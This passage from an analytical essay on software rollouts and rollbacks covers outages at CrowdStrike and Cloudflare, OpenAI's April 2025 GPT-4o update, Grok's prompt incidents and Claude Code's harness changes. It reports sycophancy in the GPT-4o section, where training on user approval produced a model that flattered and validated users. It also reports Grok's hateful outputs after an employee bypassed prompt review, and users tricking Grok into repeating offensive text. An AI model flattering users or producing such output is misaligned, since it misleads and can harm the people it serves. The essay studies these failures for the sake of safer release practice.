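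The tests missed the mismatch because they used wildcards. Every pattern written for CrowdStrike's 12 fixed automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test on 5 March also passed, using a pattern that matched any value. The company then released four sets of patterns to customers between 5 March and 24 April. These also had wildcards in that field, and they worked as expected.

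A program called the Content Validator checked each new file before release. The sensor code supplied only 20 values, but the validator compared the file with the definition, which specified 21. So on 19 July it approved a file that had a specific pattern to match against the 21st value. When a sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list and used whatever was in memory there as an address. The sensor's driver runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so this error crashed the whole computer.

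CrowdStrike gave the earlier successful releases as one reason for trusting the July file. None of those four releases required a sensor to read the 21st value, so they did not test whether a sensor could do so safely. If each of the millions of computers that received them counted as a successful trial, the rule of three would put the failure rate close to zero, but that estimate would not apply to the July file. Loading the July file on one test computer and opening a named pipe would have been enough to reveal the fault.

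CrowdStrike also puts each new Windows release of the sensor through Microsoft's hardware certification programme, and the sensor uses the latest data files during those tests. The resulting certificate covers the sensor with those files, which CrowdStrike can replace the same day. The company sends 10 to 12 content updates a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. At that rate, it would have sent well over a thousand between the February release and 19 July.

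### Reversed in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In that time it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, and CRN reports that it disrupted air travel, health care and businesses for several days. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout those 78 minutes were unharmed.

Withdrawing the file was not enough to fix computers that had already crashed. They had to stay running and online long enough to download a corrected file. But the sensor had saved the bad file to disk, and its driver loads early when Windows starts so that malicious software can't start first. A computer could therefore restart, load the bad file and crash again before downloading the good one. In many cases, someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that, as of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online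 was about 99% of the number before the update. This was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

Withdrawing the file sooner would have helped, but if the crashes had come at an even rate, about a million computers would still have failed in the first ten minutes. To keep the number of repairs manageable, CrowdStrike would have had to limit how many computers received the file at first.

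### Cloudflare and the firewall rule of 2019

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Like CrowdStrike, it released software in stages but sent out rules and settings much faster. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by the company's John Graham-Cumming (2019), describes how this caused a 27-minute outage.

Cloudflare released new program versions over hours or days, first to a site that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three larger trial sites and finally to everyone. But it sent firewall rules to all its machines worldwide through a system called Quicksilver, usually in under three seconds. On 2 July an engineer released a rule with a badly written search pattern, which overloaded the processors handling web traffic. The rule had passed a large set of tests, which checked whether the firewall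 blocked the right requests but did not measure how much processing power it used.

Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, but kept the option of instant release during active attacks. Quicksilver still sent other kinds of settings to the whole network within seconds, so a similar outage remained possible, although Graham-Cumming believed the company's changes would prevent one from ever happening again.

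### November 2025: a list of features that grew too long

Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. A file lists the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses to make this estimate. Cloudflare produced a new version of the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up as bots changed.

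Within hours of the failure on 18 November, Cloudflare (2025) published an account of what went wrong. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that generated the feature list, to improve security and reliability. The change let the database's users see a second set of table descriptions. The query that built the list did not specify which set to use, so the list now contained duplicates. The software handling web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When a longer list arrived, the software stopped with an error, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

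Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size and that the model used about 60 features. Twice 60 is only 120, which is below the limit, so the file must have listed more features than the model used even before it grew, or it must have more than doubled. Either way, the limit protected memory, but the software wasn't set up to keep the previous file when a new one was too long.

The engineers were applying the permissions change to the database gradually, but any part of the database could generate the file for the entire network. Every five minutes, the whole network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part had run the query. A staged rollout limits harm only if each stage affects a limited group of users, and this change could affect all of them from the first stage.

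The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked to the engineers more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down at about this time. This was a coincidence, but it strengthened the suspicion of an attack.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. The team then worked until 13:05 on a storage service that was failing because of the fault. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new files and tested an old one, and at 14:30 they sent the old file to the whole network. The rollback worked because the previous file was still good and the servers could receive it, but the team had spent most of the three hours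 finding out what to roll back.

Some services took until 17:06 to recover. People who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel tried again at once, which overloaded it. An older version of the traffic software produced no error pages with the same file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors.

The outage also led other companies to make rushed changes. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for them to consider afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

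### December 2025: switching off a test tool

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was responding to an emergency. Researchers had disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The flaw let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed (2025).

Cloudflare's firewall inspected up to 128 KB of each request's content. A popular system for building React websites accepted up to 1 MB by default, so Cloudflare decided to raise its limit to match. The engineers released this change gradually, despite the urgency (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, so they switched it off.

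The command to switch off the tool reached every server within seconds and caused the outage. The engineers had used a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, and it took its instructions from the global configuration system, which could not release changes in stages. There seemed to be little reason for caution, because the team was following the standard written procedure and the tool did not affect customers' traffic.

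But Cloudflare had never before used the kill switch on a rule that runs another set of rules, as the test tool's rule did. The older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, then failed with an error when it looked for results that did not exist. The mistake had been in the code for years. The error did not occur in the newer version of the software, for which Cloudflare had rewritten this code in a language with stricter checks.

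Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that this chain of events began when the test tool reached a size limit. The staged rollout revealed that problem while it was still harmless, but the engineers then responded with a change that they did not roll out in stages.

The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled. If the engineers had first switched off the tool on a random 1% of the network, the same mistake would have affected about 0.28% of traffic. It would also have been easy to notice, because with 28% of requests failing in that part of the network, a random sample of 20 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one failure. The 1% would have to be random, because a trial on servers running only the newer software would have found nothing.

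The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the change as seemingly innocent but global. Cloudflare was already reviewing the global system because of the November outage, but had not finished carrying out its plans to prevent such failures.

### What each company changed

Knight had responded too narrowly to an earlier error. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data to generate real price quotes. It corrected the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The 2013 settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant for a broader review, covering how it wrote and installed software, what its staff should do in an incident, and how automatic limits could block orders before they reached the market. Such limits are particularly useful because they can stop a fault that nobody has diagnosed. Knight also paid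 $12 million. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

CrowdStrike corrected the fault itself in several places. By 27 July 2024, its build tools were checking that each definition expected as many values as the sensor supplied. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and extended it to older versions with a hotfix. Finally, it made its validator reject anything but a wildcard in the 21st field, which prevented the failure on sensors that still had the fault.

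CrowdStrike also began testing each field with real patterns and releasing each data file in stages, with a pause after each stage to check for crashes and other problems. Customers can now choose when and where to install the files. According to The Record, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that the company had begun treating content updates as code. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that, even with these precautions, the company was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day.

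Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network after the December outage, and two weeks later published *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to release settings in the same way as software. The company also admitted in the plan that repairs took too long in both outages. Its security controls kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on the services that had failed. In 2019, too, engineers could not immediately log in to the panel they needed to disable the firewall.

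By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished this work. According to its *Code Orange* report of that month, a new system called Snapstone groups settings into packages, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps the old one. If it has no old file, it can let traffic through without a bot score. Engineers now have backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April.

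Cloudflare also turned lessons from the outages into written rules for programmers, and it uses AI to check all its code against them. It expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because the bad file caused errors as soon as a server loaded it, but a similar prediction in 2019 proved too optimistic.

### An outage caused by the safety work

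One of Cloudflare's improvements caused another outage before the programme was complete. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach them. Staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer asked, and engineers automated the removals to make them safer.

According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the task was meant to request a list of only the blocks awaiting deletion. Its request named the right option but gave it no value, so the server ignored the option and returned every block. The task then began deleting them all. The engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take, but not a task making changes automatically.

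The task worked through the list gradually, so it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Stopping the task did not restore the blocks, but many customers could restore theirs through the control panel. For about 300 blocks, the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to rebuild those settings and send them to every machine. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline covers about an hour less.

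The task deleted an average of 22 blocks a minute. An automatic limit of 50 blocks would have stopped it within about three minutes, whatever the cause of the error. Cloudflare has since planned a similar limit to stop changes that spread too quickly or too widely.

Cloudflare was already building a system that could quickly return customers' settings to an earlier state, but it was not ready when the February 20 outage happened. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, sees this difficulty as unavoidable, because a known risk remains until engineers finish removing it, however hard they work, and removing it requires changes to a live system, any of which can go wrong.

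The time it took to stop each bad change was often a poor guide to the time needed for repairs:

| Failure | Bad change stopped after | Recovery | Damage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Loss of over $460 million | Unwanted shares |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online as of 29 July | Crashed computers |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 27 minutes | 70 minutes | Firewall switched off |
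| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes | Overloaded and stuck services |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | None reported |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | About 5 hours | Deleted settings |

A rollback restores the earlier version of a program or file, but it does not cancel trades, restart computers or bring back deleted records. For an AI model that only answers questions, returning to the old version may be enough to prevent further harm. If the model can send payments or delete files, the operator also needs a way to reverse those actions, or a limit on how much the model can do before someone checks.

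### Is there time to release a security update in stages?

Companies have good reason to want instant security updates, because someone often publishes a working example of an attack soon after researchers disclose a flaw. Graham-Cumming recalls that attempts to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint rose sharply soon after it was disclosed in 2019. Cloudflare can protect a website before its owner has installed a patch, but only if the protection arrives before the attackers, so a release process that takes days would be too slow.

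Frequent updates also make the average benefit of each delay look small. In 2019 Cloudflare handled 476 firewall rule changes in 60 days, or about 2,900 a year. Suppose that one change in 3,000 would take down the whole network for 30 minutes, and that a five-minute trial would catch 90% of those. The trial would prevent an average of about half a second of total outage per change. If a rule would block an attack on thousands of websites, delaying it by five minutes might well do more harm than that.

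But this argument applies only to changes that would block an attack, and none of the changes that caused these outages clearly did so. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was in a trial mode that blocked nothing. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The feature file of November 2025 was a routine refresh that replaced one only minutes old, and the command of December 2025 switched off a test tool. Even the change that dealt with the React flaw went out in stages. Delaying these updates by a few minutes would have done little harm, and the companies sent them instantly because they sent all updates of that type instantly.

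A few minutes would probably also have been enough to reveal these faults in a trial group. In all three of Cloudflare's worldwide outages, automatic checks triggered alerts about three minutes after the problem began. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, which would usually happen soon. A fault affecting 1% of traffic might not trigger an alert designed for the whole network, so engineers would have to compare the trial group with everyone else, as Google recommends.

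A short trial can still miss slow or silent faults, such as a detection file that fails to catch a type of attack. It also delays protection for most customers. A security company could reduce the harm from this delay by including the customers most at risk of attack in the trial, though a crash may also hurt those customers most.

CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when to update, but this has a similar drawback. A hospital that waits an hour avoids a faulty file only if someone else installs it first and the company notices the crash. If every cautious customer waits an hour, they will all install the file at once. The company therefore still needs a group of machines that get each update early and are similar enough to the rest to fail in the same way.

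By December 2025, Cloudflare had concluded that near-instant changes to its whole network were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Its 2026 report says that in most cases its internal settings no longer spread instantly, so some may still do so. An exception makes sense for a rule that blocks an attack already under way, especially if an automatic limit can stop the rule when errors rise. If engineers can also use the exception for routine changes, as Cloudflare's procedure allowed in 2019, they will probably use it much more often for those than for emergencies.

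## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small trial can reveal a crash within minutes, but it is poor at catching a fault that users enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version had done well in a trial with real users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

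About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, short explanation of the update. OpenAI published a much fuller explanation on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds several things the company left out.

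### How the reward changed

To make each update, OpenAI takes a base model and trains it on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

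Engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The changes in OpenAI's April update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

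An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores higher when

0.4 × w > 0.2 × (1 − w)

which happens once w exceeds one third. At a weight of 20%, the honest answer still wins. A second new signal with the same bias would also do no damage at 20%. But if engineers add both, the two signals have 40% of the weight between them, and training starts to favour flattery. Tests of each change alone would miss this, so everything depends on the tests of the combined model.

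### Four kinds of review

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this research part of the release process. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

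The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm. They also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track its progress than to block a launch. None of these tests covered whether the model would flatter an ordinary person about a bad business plan.

In a third kind of review, experienced staff talked to the model at length to see how it behaved. The company informally called these sessions "vibe checks".

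Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version while the rest kept the old one. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way, and one called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

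This trial had little chance of exposing the fault, because it measured users' approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to evaluate it, so a favourable result partly showed that the training had worked as intended. A larger trial would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

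The company's first explanation also blamed a focus on short-term feedback. A user may rate one compliment highly but be irritated by the fiftieth, or may have acted on bad advice by then. A rating of a single answer doesn't capture these later effects.

### The testers who thought it felt off

Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem but nobody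 recorded it as an objection to the release.

OpenAI then had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who made the decision.

A company should sometimes trust its metrics over its employees' unease. A few employees are not typical of 500 million users, and a team that cares about tone will probably find something to dislike in most new versions. If any unease could stop a release, few updates would go out. But delaying the April update would have done little harm. It was not a hotfix, so h in the earlier inequality was small. Waiting another week would mainly have postponed some improvements in memory and in answering science questions, though OpenAI may also have worried about its competitors.

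OpenAI could have measured the testers' impression in less than a week. If, to use invented figures, the old version praised 20% of obviously bad plans and the new one praised 50%, testing each version on about 40 such plans would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A subtler change would need more prompts. Someone would also have had to put the suspicion into words first, which is harder if testers can say only that the model feels wrong.

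### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, which gave users little idea what to look out for.

Complaints began at once. One user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke, and ChatGPT replied that the plan "has potential". Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had decided to withdraw the update. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier weights on Monday 28 April. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post in which Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free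 users and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day.

The first correction came about three days after the first users received the update, and the full reversal took about two more days. By the time complaints had built up, every user had the new version. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users for the weekend, about 25 million people would still have been using the update, surely enough to produce complaints.

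The Sunday hotfix reworded the system prompt, which was quick but could not fully repair the model. Training had built the tendency to flatter into the weights, and an instruction not to flatter could only partly counteract it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than further training. The new prompt reduced the harm while engineers carried out the Monday rollback, which was slower but replaced the weights.

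OpenAI's accounts do not describe any tests of the emergency prompt. Even if the prompt was untested, releasing it was less risky than releasing untested weights, because staff could have replaced a bad prompt as quickly as they had added it.

### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman acknowledged that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was among them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the faults that HH had added, but milder sycophancy remained in the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

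The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how much harm the April update did, because it was in full use for only a few days and some of the conversations had begun before it. They do suggest that the versions before and after the update were not a safe baseline.

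A regression test would have had the same weakness. Comparing HH only with GG would have shown how much worse HH was, but GG would have passed by definition. OpenAI needed a limit on sycophancy that did not depend on the previous version's behaviour.

### Which reforms OpenAI carried out

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its trials, give more weight to expert judgement, add an "alpha" testing phase for volunteers, and announce small changes more fully.

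OpenAI did build a sycophancy test, and the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early trials with live users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These improvements are large, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the test may miss some of the same problems as the training, as the thumbs-up ratings did in April. A check by people who did not help design the score would be more convincing.

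Later reviews shifted towards emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October 2025. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations on these subjects by 65–80%. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that OpenAI then made tests of both subjects a standard part of its pre-release review. That document contains no sycophancy score, and neither does *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 models. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can no longer track the results across releases.

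It is harder to tell whether the new tests can stop a release. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI released it while investigating the decline. The warning was clearer for the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated conversations about self-harm described earlier, 9.9% of its messages broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI released that model too, after a trial with live users showed no such increase.

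This looks much like the choice of April 2025, when a good result from live users also outweighed a warning. But the later trial was better designed, since it looked for harmful answers instead of counting approval. OpenAI had promised to consider such problems as possible reasons to block a release, not to block every release that scored worse than the last. The newer trials are limited by their size. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If seven of them received a bad answer from the old version, and ten or eleven from the new one, chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI notes that these measurements have wide error bars.

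OpenAI has improved its announcements. Its release notes now record changes as small as a new default tone or fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers. They also record a faster rollback in June 2025, after automatic monitoring found that a version of the o4-mini model less than a week old was producing more flagged content. But the notes are still incomplete. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time one model spent reasoning and mistakenly applied the change to users who had chosen extended reasoning as well. It restored their setting 25 days later, and the notes did not mention the January change until that day.

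Users can now choose among several personalities and adjust the chatbot's warmth, as OpenAI promised. OpenAI does not mention an alpha phase in its release notes up to May 2026.

TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think the flattery is as bad as ever, while its reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person prove little either way. Sycophancy can also develop over the course of a conversation. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected an obvious falsehood, then repeated it after the user had insisted several times. A test that scores single answers would miss this. One of the universities adds that AI companies have made substantial changes since that study.

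### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI learned in August 2025 that removing a model can cause as much protest as making one worse. It removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, and ITPro reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

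Some objections were practical. OpenAI (2026) explains that paying customers had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. Someone who has spent months learning how to phrase requests for one model may get worse results from its successor, even if the successor is better on average. For these users, the replacement caused negative flips that no general benchmark would measure. OpenAI recognises this problem for organisations and lets them keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt.

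Users' attachment to GPT-4o is harder to weigh. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, so some users were asking the company to bring back the sycophancy it had been trying to remove. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already unhappy may have used ChatGPT more.

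OpenAI also faced pressure from users over later updates. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, was released in November and had a slightly lower safety score for emotional reliance. The people weighing that score against popularity were again under pressure to favour popularity, though the timing does not prove that this pressure led to the lower score.

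On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people, although the number on any one day would be lower.

Users campaigned under #keep4o, and some raised worries about accessibility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. Others tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

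ChatGPT's users had 15 days' notice, while software developers had about three months before they lost the corresponding chat model, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI has since allowed longer for some withdrawals, giving 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3 in May 2026. A long notice period suits a model that is merely old. If the model is also harming some of the people most attached to it, a longer period gives them more time to adjust but also prolongs their exposure to the harm.

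## Grok and Claude Code: behaviour changed without retraining

OpenAI could soften GPT-4o's behaviour on a Sunday night because a system prompt is only text. For the same reason, one employee or one piece of forgotten code can change how a chatbot answers millions of people without changing its weights. This happened several times in 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and its answers were so outrageous that users noticed within hours. Anthropic's changes to the software around its Claude models caused much milder faults, some of which took weeks to trace.

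### Who could edit Grok's prompt

Users of Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025), so one person could evidently rewrite the instructions behind every answer at that time. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

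By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it. Gizmodo quotes the company's statement that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. When people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog, Grok began bringing up an unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa, and it did so for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not name the person responsible.

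On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. The evidence is weak because the text of that prompt came from Grok's own output. But an instruction written for one subject can easily affect others, and a test limited to the intended subject would miss those effects.

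xAI admitted that the edit had "circumvented" its existing review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The new checks were the most important promise, because a review does little good if an employee can skip it.

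Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check only one layer of the system. The Decoder notes that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump were still milder in April than before the February edit, although xAI said it had left the prompt unchanged. Further training or a filter could explain this, and neither would appear on GitHub.

### July 2025: old instructions return

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares posts for Grok. According to a statement by xAI (2025), the update unexpectedly added eleven discarded instructions to the model's input. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post and reply like a human.

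During the 16 hours the update ran, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. The company said its other services using Grok models were unaffected, which supports its view that the weights did not cause the behaviour.

To find the cause, xAI used ablation, removing parts of the system to see how its behaviour changed. It blamed three of the instructions, including the one about tone. Matching the tone is harmless in a friendly conversation, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to produce more. A test that used only ordinary posts could therefore have missed the problem.

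Another possible cause is a deliberate change to the published prompt. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The Decoder adds that the instruction applied only to claims that were "well substantiated". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday 8 July. xAI's later explanation did not mention the instruction.

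The timing favours xAI's account, because the weekend edit had been live for about a day or more before the software update, and the notorious posts date from 8 July. But both sets of instructions were in force by then, and xAI did not report whether the old instructions produced the same behaviour without the weekend edit. The two may have done more harm together than either would have alone. Jewish Insider reports that Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave lawmakers the same explanation as the company's statement, but her account does not independently confirm it.

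### Why the promised controls did not stop it

The controls promised in May protected the prompt from unapproved edits. In July, a software update introduced the harmful text, apparently without anyone breaking a rule. Nobody could have found the old instructions by reading the published file, because they were not in it. The weekend edit was public, and journalists had reported it by 7 July, but outsiders could not block it. Review also depends on the judgement of reviewers, who can approve a bad instruction.

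xAI says it evaluates each new model, connects it to Grok's functions on X, and then tests the prompt and tools against the range of personas found there. It does not say whether it repeated those tests for the July update. An engineer changing the code that handles posts might not have thought of it as a change to Grok's behaviour at all.

A simple precaution would have been to compare the complete text reaching the model with the approved text before each release. This would have immediately shown the eleven extra instructions, even if nobody could predict their effect. Access control would then have covered every program that can add instructions, as well as the people who can edit the main file.

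The promised monitoring also worked slowly. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but, even if that was just before noon, took more than three hours to switch Grok off. Like Knight Capital's technicians, its staff investigated while the faulty system kept running. In a same-day statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly.

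xAI deleted the old instructions and tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had set it off. It also promised better monitoring and further checks before release, without giving details. The repairs continued on 15 July, when Willison (2025) found new lines in the prompt for the next model, Grok 4. They told it not to trust websites or X posts about its own identity, in order to fix a problem with Grok giving its surname as Hitler. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to an instruction not to search those sources, so this hotfix needed a correction of its own.

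Later incidents had different or unknown causes. In August 2026, users got Grok to post offensive messages by asking it to repeat text from their profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). The same month, some users received strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reports that the company called this a rare glitch while its status page showed no incidents. In November, two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images, but the dispute described in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) is about a product feature. xAI does not appear to have disclosed another unauthorised prompt edit since May 2025.

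### Claude Code: less reasoning by default

Claude Code users began complaining in March 2026 that the assistant had become worse at programming. On 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and system prompt. The changes did not affect the model's weights or the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude.

The first was the switch from high to medium reasoning effort on 4 March. In Anthropic's tests, which predicted the result fairly well, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and was much faster on most tasks. But the company misjudged what users wanted. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the Hacker News forum as bcherny, defended the setting as a "sweet spot" for most users. However, an average over most tasks is a poor guide to the hardest ones, where extra reasoning is likely to help most.

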